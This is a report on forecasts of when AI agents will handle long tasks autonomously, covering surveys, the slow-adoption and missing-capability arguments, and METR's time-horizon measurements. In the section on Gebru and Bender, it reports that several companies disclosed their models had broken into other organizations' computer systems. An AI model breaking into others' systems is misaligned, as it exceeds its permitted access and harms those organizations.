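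In OpenAI's spending projections, growth in computing power slows from about 2028. In a forecast based on these projections, agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 without the slowdown. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The supporting experiment is small, covering two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within these families, the time horizon rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, models would reach 50% success on week-long tasks seven years behind the trend instead of two.

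These dates already look late. If agents can finish week-long tasks now, month-long tasks are about two doublings away. Even at seven months per doubling, agents would reach them in early 2028, before a slowdown on OpenAI's schedule would have much effect. Progress also sped up in 2024 without faster growth in computing power, which suggests that it is less closely tied to computing power than the rule implies. A slowdown could still delay when agents can do tasks that take people many months or that require very high reliability.

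### What groups of forecasters predict

Large groups of forecasters mostly give later dates than the modellers, and their answers depend heavily on the question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

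The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 survey round. Panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as the person.

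Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Its main question on the subject is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" A companion question covers the first "weakly general" system.

| Who was asked | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
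| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, assuming it does so before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2047 | |
| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | 25% by March 2028, 75% by October 2036 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, 2026 | First weakly general AI system | September 2027 | 25% by September 2026, 75% by November 2029 |

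The AI researchers' median forecasts for tasks and for occupations are 69 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Perhaps thinking about specific jobs made them more aware of the difficulties those jobs involve.

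The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. People who named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Answers from those who gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, implied 34 years. Another method assumed steady growth. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their field had come since they entered it, and extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, or about 2042.

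The LEAP median of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying the forecast's conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. AGI then becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

For an earlier LEAP question, expert panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would decide in 2030 that progress best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the chance of that scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal gives the example of someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If this person expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time and to mistake slower progress for it 20% of the time, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is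 36%. Their best estimate of the percentage of panellists could be about 35% or about 20%, depending on how the institute scores it. The institute corrected its report, but nobody knows which question the panellists thought they were answering. Another critic objected that even the "slow" scenario had household robots making coffee by 2030, so respondents could not choose a truly slow future.

Metaculus forecasts have moved back and forth. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025. It had moved to June 2033 by late October 2025, according to the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and it returned to November 2030 during 2026. The definitions stayed on the site throughout, so these shifts of about three years in each direction came from forecasters changing their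 estimates.

### Fast agents, slow automation

The same LEAP experts who put AGI around 2050 expect agents to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters say 2028 and the public 2037. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Experts had been too cautious before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after experts were surveyed, a model reached the score on a hard programming benchmark that the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress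 over the past 18 months even more than experts did.

A forecaster who is wrong about benchmarks isn't necessarily wrong about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still expect AGI late, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about it. It gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. An expert who holds Erdil's view could see agents pass every software test earlier than expected and still keep a forecast of 2050 for AGI.

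This view predicts that in 2030 agents will be very capable but work will have changed much less. Agents would handle a day's programming fairly reliably, and the middle values of Kwa's inputs imply that AI could do about 95% of AI research tasks by the start of that year. Yet Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP forecasters expected generative AI to assist with only 18% of work hours in 2030.

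The forecasts for 2036 differ sharply. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers by then, and Metaculus forecasters give nearly a 75% chance that someone will have announced a general AI system. The LEAP experts' figures imply less than a 20% chance of AGI by their definition. On average, they still give AI a 70% chance of being at least as important as electricity by 2040. Most of them expect broad automation to begin in the 2030s and take decades to finish.

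## The view that autonomy will come slowly or needs new methods

Two arguments lead people to expect slow change. One is that AI may become extremely capable, but hospitals, banks and law firms will still take decades to put it to use. The other is that current models lack an ability that long unsupervised work requires, so someone will have to find a new method first. A language model proving a famous theorem would weaken the second argument but not the first.

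### Why capable AI could still spread slowly

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will be adopted slowly. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at a pace that people and institutions largely set. This is their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it.

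Their argument depends on separating invention, which produces new methods such as the language model, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from adoption, which is the decision to use those products.

Invention can be quick when a computer can run all the tests. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Products that have to work in the real world also improve through repeated testing, but far more slowly. As self-driving cars improve, they can drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improves them further. This process took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Office work is mostly less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still cost money, and much of the knowledge it requires is in people's heads rather than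 in documents an AI could learn from.

Adoption adds another delay. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

Institutions have good reason to be even slower in safety-critical work. One company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Errors like this are hard to spot in a complex model, and a hospital that has used one faulty tool will want a long trial before it trusts the next.

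Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology* (also the title of the essay), give figures for early adoption. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of these ranges imply a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used it. By these figures, AI was already useful, and its total effect was small mainly because people used it so little.

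Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of important tasks for commercial reasons, since an agent that a company can't control will make too many expensive mistakes. The control they have in mind uses methods that engineers already rely on, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a program can access, and automatic cut-offs. They don't expect someone to approve every action, because that would remove most of the benefit and the reviewer would soon approve actions without checking them. As an example, they cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

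On this view, people will spend a growing share of their work telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. In a July 2026 interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan went further and predicted that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. People would keep the work they can't specify precisely, including deciding what to do next, because the unknown unknowns make it too risky to hand over.

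In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance puts on accuracy.

### The same argument in 2026

This view does not require AI to be weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that readers who had adopted their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

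Narayanan updated the argument, partly to address reliability, in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a company can then safely give it, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team measured whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell when they had failed, and failed in ways that people could undo. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

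Narayanan also explained why programming agents had not replaced software engineers. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into a customer's systems and taking responsibility for it. Writing and debugging the code was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a team would finish in two thirds of the time, making it 1.5 times as productive.

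That ceiling is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Coding may be a larger part of AI research than of ordinary software engineering. But if the proportions are similar and the estimate is right, AI must already be helping with more than code. The 2025 essay's remark that AI appeared to have a modest effect on real software engineering is out of date inside the leading AI companies.

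Narayanan's forecast holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. Narayanan thinks a company could achieve this in the laboratory without putting many people out of work. A system might greatly improve its own speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, but make little progress on creativity, which is harder to measure. Even a brilliant medical AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy eventually, even if models stop improving, but thinks clearing the practical barriers may take a couple of decades.

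Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization called STABL on 10 November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. One of its four research areas is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. By then, they expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between checkable tasks and open-ended ones, and note that agents in their tests produced research papers that expert reviewers rejected. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was unsurprised when models fell short on METR's new open-ended tasks later that month.

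Those who expect faster progress have a good answer for AI research, because AI companies use the agents they develop and don't have to wait for a hospital or a regulator. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, only the few leading companies need to adopt AI before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. The answer is much weaker for office work. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could exist in 2028 while most offices still worked much as they do now, in which case both the faster and slower forecasts would be correct.

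Another reply concerns the jobs Narayanan expects people to keep. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a person can. If it does, it will also be able to supervise other AIs, and people will have no special advantage in oversight. Wherever AI falls short, theahura suggests, a company can pay enough people to record themselves doing the work and train the next model on the recordings. This might well work for one job after another. But even if it succeeds completely, it could take many years, because each set of recordings takes time to collect and people's most valuable judgements may leave little to record.

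### The argument from learning on the job

The case that models lack something essential has several versions. The one most directly about agents concerns continual learning, the ability to go on learning while at work. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became one of its best-known advocates. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People become good at a job mainly by doing it. They get feedback, notice their own mistakes and learn how their particular workplace operates.
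2. A language model's internal settings stay fixed while it works. It can keep notes, but notes preserve only part of what a person would have learned.
3. Developers can't teach a model every job in advance, because too much of what matters is specific to one workplace.
4. Agents will therefore not replace most office workers until someone finds a way for them to learn on the job.

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving research, gave a similar estimate that October. He thought it more accurate to speak of "the decade of agents" than to call 2025 the year of agents, as people had been doing. Agents could not learn continually or use a computer well, among other failings,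 and he expected the fixes to take about ten years. He had learned from self-driving that going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as reaching 90%, and that each further nine takes as much again.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection when he told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would probably write, whereas an intelligent being learns what will happen when it acts and adjusts when it is wrong. He therefore expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and doubted that language models were even a useful starting point. Years earlier, he had put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040.

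Results from 2026 count against parts of this view. Karpathy had found agents of little help with an unusual programming project in 2025, but within months he reported going from writing most of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. Sutton's doubts about starting from language models also look wrong, at least for checkable tasks, since the models behind the year's mathematical proofs began as language models and then became much better through reinforcement learning. Sutton was right that learning by trial and error would be powerful. But this learning happens before the model is deployed, so the second premise of the argument still describes most agents, and the decade Karpathy forecast runs until 2035.

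Patel has since shortened the forecast. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel attributed the change to debates and to AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

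Patel still accepts much of the original argument. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, and maintains that the missing learning abilities make models less productive. But Patel has changed their view of how long this obstacle will last. If automated AI research can find the missing method, as Kokotajlo also argues, the limits of today's models are weak evidence of what models will lack in 2030. The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that AI research can be done without learning on the job, since researchers also learn to choose good experiments by doing research.

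Ege Erdil, the Mechanize co-founder who has long expected slower progress, has not changed his view as much as Patel has. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast recorded with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel found that the two agreed on far more than he had expected, including that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

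### The argument from models of the world

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. LeCun's argument has these steps:

1. To act sensibly over many steps, an agent must be able to predict what its actions will do.
2. People and animals learn to make such predictions mostly by watching the world and acting in it.
3. Text leaves out most of this knowledge, because everyone already has it and nobody needs to write it down.
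4. A language model also produces its answer one small piece at a time, so its mistakes build up.
5. Human-level AI therefore needs a different design, which learns a model of the world from sources such as video and uses it to plan.

LeCun has put the fourth step in mathematical form. If each piece of an answer has a chance e of going wrong, and no mistake can be undone, the chance that an answer of n pieces is correct is

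(1 − e)^n

If one piece in every thousand is wrong on average, an answer of 1,000 pieces is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces about once in 22,000 attempts. If this described agents accurately, they would almost always fail at long tasks.

The calculation fails for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem until November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. At one permanent mistake per million lines, a proof that long would come out right about once in 24 million attempts. But a program finds the mistakes in such work and the model tries again, so they are not permanent. The calculation could still be a fair guide to judgement tasks, where an agent may build on an early mistake for days before anyone notices.

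The evidence so far goes against some of LeCun's specific predictions. In January 2022 he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. The deadline is 2030, but the strongest agents of 2026 are still built around language models. LeCun still makes the argument, and he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models.

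Robots are a better test of LeCun's central claim than proofs and programs, which don't depend on knowing how objects behave. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical jobs at roughly human speed, and will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store. If language models with modest additions can do both, that would refute most of LeCun's argument. If they fail at both while continuing to prove theorems, he will have been right about an important limit, though one that affects physical work more than office work.

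### The argument from learning new skills

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objects to the way people judge intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined it as efficiency at acquiring new skills, taking into account how much the learner already knew and how much practice it had. The argument about agents follows from that definition:

1. Enough practice or stored knowledge can produce skill at almost any fixed task, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.
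2. Language models acquire their skills from enormous numbers of examples. A person can often understand a new kind of problem after seeing two or three.
3. Anyone who works alone for long enough meets problems that nobody prepared them for.
4. Agents will therefore be dependable only in areas that their developers have covered, until they can learn from far fewer examples.

Chollet's proposed remedy combines neural networks with a search for a short program that explains the few examples available. Narayanan's July talk describes Chollet's related idea that people need so few examples because their memory can hold only a few things at once. This limit forces them to build complicated ideas out of a small number of simple ones, which are easy to reuse. Narayanan adds that people can improve how they see a problem while they work on it, and so find it easier when they return to it the next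 morning. Current AI can't do this, in Narayanan's view, and research on continual learning mostly focuses on stopping models from forgetting old facts and skills. Narayanan presents these ideas as hypotheses that still need testing.

In 2025, Chollet cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, or around 2030, after reasoning models had done far better than their predecessors on his own puzzle test. He disagrees with the AI Futures Project more about which methods AGI will need than about when it will arrive.

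The mathematical results of 2026 contradict a cruder claim that people often attach to Chollet's argument, that language models only retrieve and rearrange solutions they have already seen. Nobody had a solution to the Riemann hypothesis for a model to retrieve. The results also made Narayanan's judgement in July, that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of insight in science, out of date. Narayanan had called creativity the epitome of a task that nobody can check, but in mathematics a program can check the proof without anyone having to judge how creative it is. The results don't contradict Chollet's claim about efficiency, because a model can find a new proof and still need vastly more practice than a mathematician does.

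People who expect faster progress usually reply that inefficient learning may be good enough, because a company can give a model more practice than any person could get in a lifetime and copy the trained model as often as it likes. That reply is convincing for work in which problems recur, but much less so for work in which each important problem comes up only once, such as running a company through an unfamiliar crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that although language models can already pick up some tasks from a few examples in a prompt, there may be no single breakthrough that extends this ability to every kind of task. Efficient learning might then arrive in one field at a time, too gradually to be dated to a particular year.

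### The view that companies are mislabelling their own conduct

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, reject the terms most forecasters use to describe agents. They wrote in September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. In *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of their article *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, they object to the phrase "rogue model". They argue that a company chose to build the software, connect it to the internet and run it with poor security, and that calling the model rogue shifts blame for those choices onto the product while making it sound impressively powerful. They complain that journalists often repeated this language without question. In their account, experts who examined the break-ins found ordinary security failures,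 and the mathematical results that companies announced that summer were less original than they had seemed.

Gebru and Bender are right that a company is responsible for what its software does, and a forecaster who treats every such incident as a sign of emerging independence will overestimate how far agents have come. But a company's responsibility for an agent doesn't determine what the agent can do. If an agent finds its own way into another company's computers without anyone directing the steps, it has shown autonomy in the sense most forecasts use, even if those computers were poorly secured and the agent's owner should pay for the damage.

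Their doubts about the mathematics look weaker since the Riemann proof. In September it was reasonable to suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, replied after the proof that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution by AI would be a warning sign (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

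## How far the length of tasks agents can finish has grown

In March 2025 the best agents had about an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour, according to METR's time horizon estimates. By November 2026 that task length had grown to about a working week. The finding of rapid growth has held up in most of the tests critics have applied. The estimates for individual models are much less certain, and their uncertainty has grown as agents have improved.

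### From a set of tasks to a single number

METR starts by assembling a set of tasks. The version of its test introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks from three collections: RE-Bench, which contains machine learning research problems; HCAST, a broader set that also covers programming and cybersecurity; and a group of very short software tasks. The shortest task takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

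METR then times contractors on these tasks. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean would be two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average would be two and a half.

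To test an agent, METR chooses a scaffold and uses a small practice set to fix faults. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

The last step turns these successes and failures into a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

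Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. METR fits h and β to the agent's record, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones so that many variants of one problem can't dominate the result.

Suppose the horizon is 320 minutes, METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, and β is 0.69. That slope is chosen for easy arithmetic, since it halves the odds of success each time the task doubles in length.

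| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 160 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 320 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 640 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 1,280 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon in this example is therefore 80 minutes. For any other slope, setting P to 0.8 makes β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equal to the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, which gives:

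80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be 160 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay the same. The gap can be large in practice. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

The headline number is for 50% success, which Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects is far below the 90% or 99% that the word "succeed" might suggest. In the example, the 99% horizon would be just over three minutes. METR replies that measuring it properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. At 99% reliability an agent may fail only once in a hundred attempts, so one broken task in a hundred would be enough to spoil the measurement. METR also expects horizons at high reliability to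 follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have done so. Marcus's objection is a good reason not to leave an agent unsupervised on a task as long as its 50% horizon, but it isn't evidence against the growth, because the 99% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% one as long as the slope stays the same.

### The trend since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the pace might have quickened in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this rested on only six data points.

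For a while, it was unclear whether the pace had quickened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might push the horizon to eight hours by then. It hadn't, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

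*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks to METR's test, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new set, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, mostly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

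The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including judgement tasks on which models did worse. Faisal, citing The Information, says the length of tasks agents can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish tasks a work week long.

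The table gives estimates for some leading models. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release or measurement | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
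| o3 | Released April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Measured May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
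| GPT-6 Astra | Measured by November 2026 | About a work week | |

These estimates don't all come from the same set of tasks, and METR corrected its calculations after publishing the estimates for GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. But a rough check gives a similar growth rate. Going from one hour in March 2025 to a 40-hour week in November 2026 takes about 5.3 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months.

The January revision also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Moving to the new set cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes made the measured growth faster, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. There is no official list of all software tasks from which to draw a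 fair sample, so part of any measured doubling time reflects which tasks METR included.

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where growth will level off. The single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted had this problem.

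### How long the long tasks really are

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of task lengths in the whole set are an expert's estimate, because METR could not get valid timings or too few people succeeded.

METR's calculation nevertheless treats each length as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included:

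- The intervals around the horizons became 14% wider.
- Taking account of people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that defeats some people is harder than the times of those who finished suggest.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

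The doubling time barely changes because it depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and those ratios stay the same. Errors that grow with the length of the task are a bigger problem. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such errors by using more skilled people for the harder tasks, and the public data can't rule this out.

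Errors in METR's estimates of task length could change the current doubling time by weeks, but they are unlikely to explain the acceleration since 2024. Suppose that METR's timings are right for one-hour tasks but that its estimates for week-long tasks are twice the true length. The best horizon would then have risen from one hour to 20 hours instead of 40, which is 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3, and the doubling time would be about 4.4 months instead of 3.6. To bring it back to the old seven months, the estimates for the longest tasks would have to be about six times the true length. An error of that size is possible for a single task, but it would be surprising as an average over many.

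It is harder to say whether the horizons themselves are too long or too short. METR's task lengths are probably too high for experts who already know a project, but allowing for failed attempts would raise them.

### What happens when agents outgrow the test

A fitted curve gives a good estimate of an agent's 50% horizon only if the test includes many tasks that the agent fails about half the time. By May 2026, the test had hardly any such tasks left. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra had already declined to take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The interval around that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test might not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model twice as good.

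*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* contains an extreme example of the same problem. The test didn't let the model write any chain of thought, and it contained few tasks long enough for the model to fail. A curve fitted to the results and extended past the real data put the horizon at 150 minutes. When the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would score zero on all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

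Running the agent more often on the same tasks would help very little. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, with the success probabilities given by a simple version of METR's curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. An agent can usually do a particular task or it can't, so a sixth run adds much less information than a new task would. METR needs more long tasks, and the November update supplies them, so the test can now measure longer work. But timing people on work that lasts for weeks is still a problem, and the lengths of these very long tasks, too, are partly estimates, as Newsroom America notes.

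### Choices in the calculation

Statistical details began to matter more as agents approached the limit of the test. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that penalises extreme values in curve fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

The shape of the curve is a larger source of uncertainty. If an agent fails a few very easy tasks, perhaps because it misunderstood the answer format, the curve falls slowly, which makes the 50% horizon too high and the 80% horizon too low. In the same March note, METR estimates that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the worked example, changes that large would lower the 50% horizon from 320 minutes to 208 and raise the 80% horizon from 80 minutes to 160.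 The official figures may therefore exaggerate the gap between the two horizons, which matters to forecasters who ask when agents will become dependable.

The choice of curve usually matters less than the choice of tasks, which METR says can double or halve a time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different fault in the curve. METR assumes that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models in the data, to show how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily up to about 2 minutes and again beyond 30 minutes, but hardly at all in between, so a 25-minute task was not much harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical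 on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard ones did.

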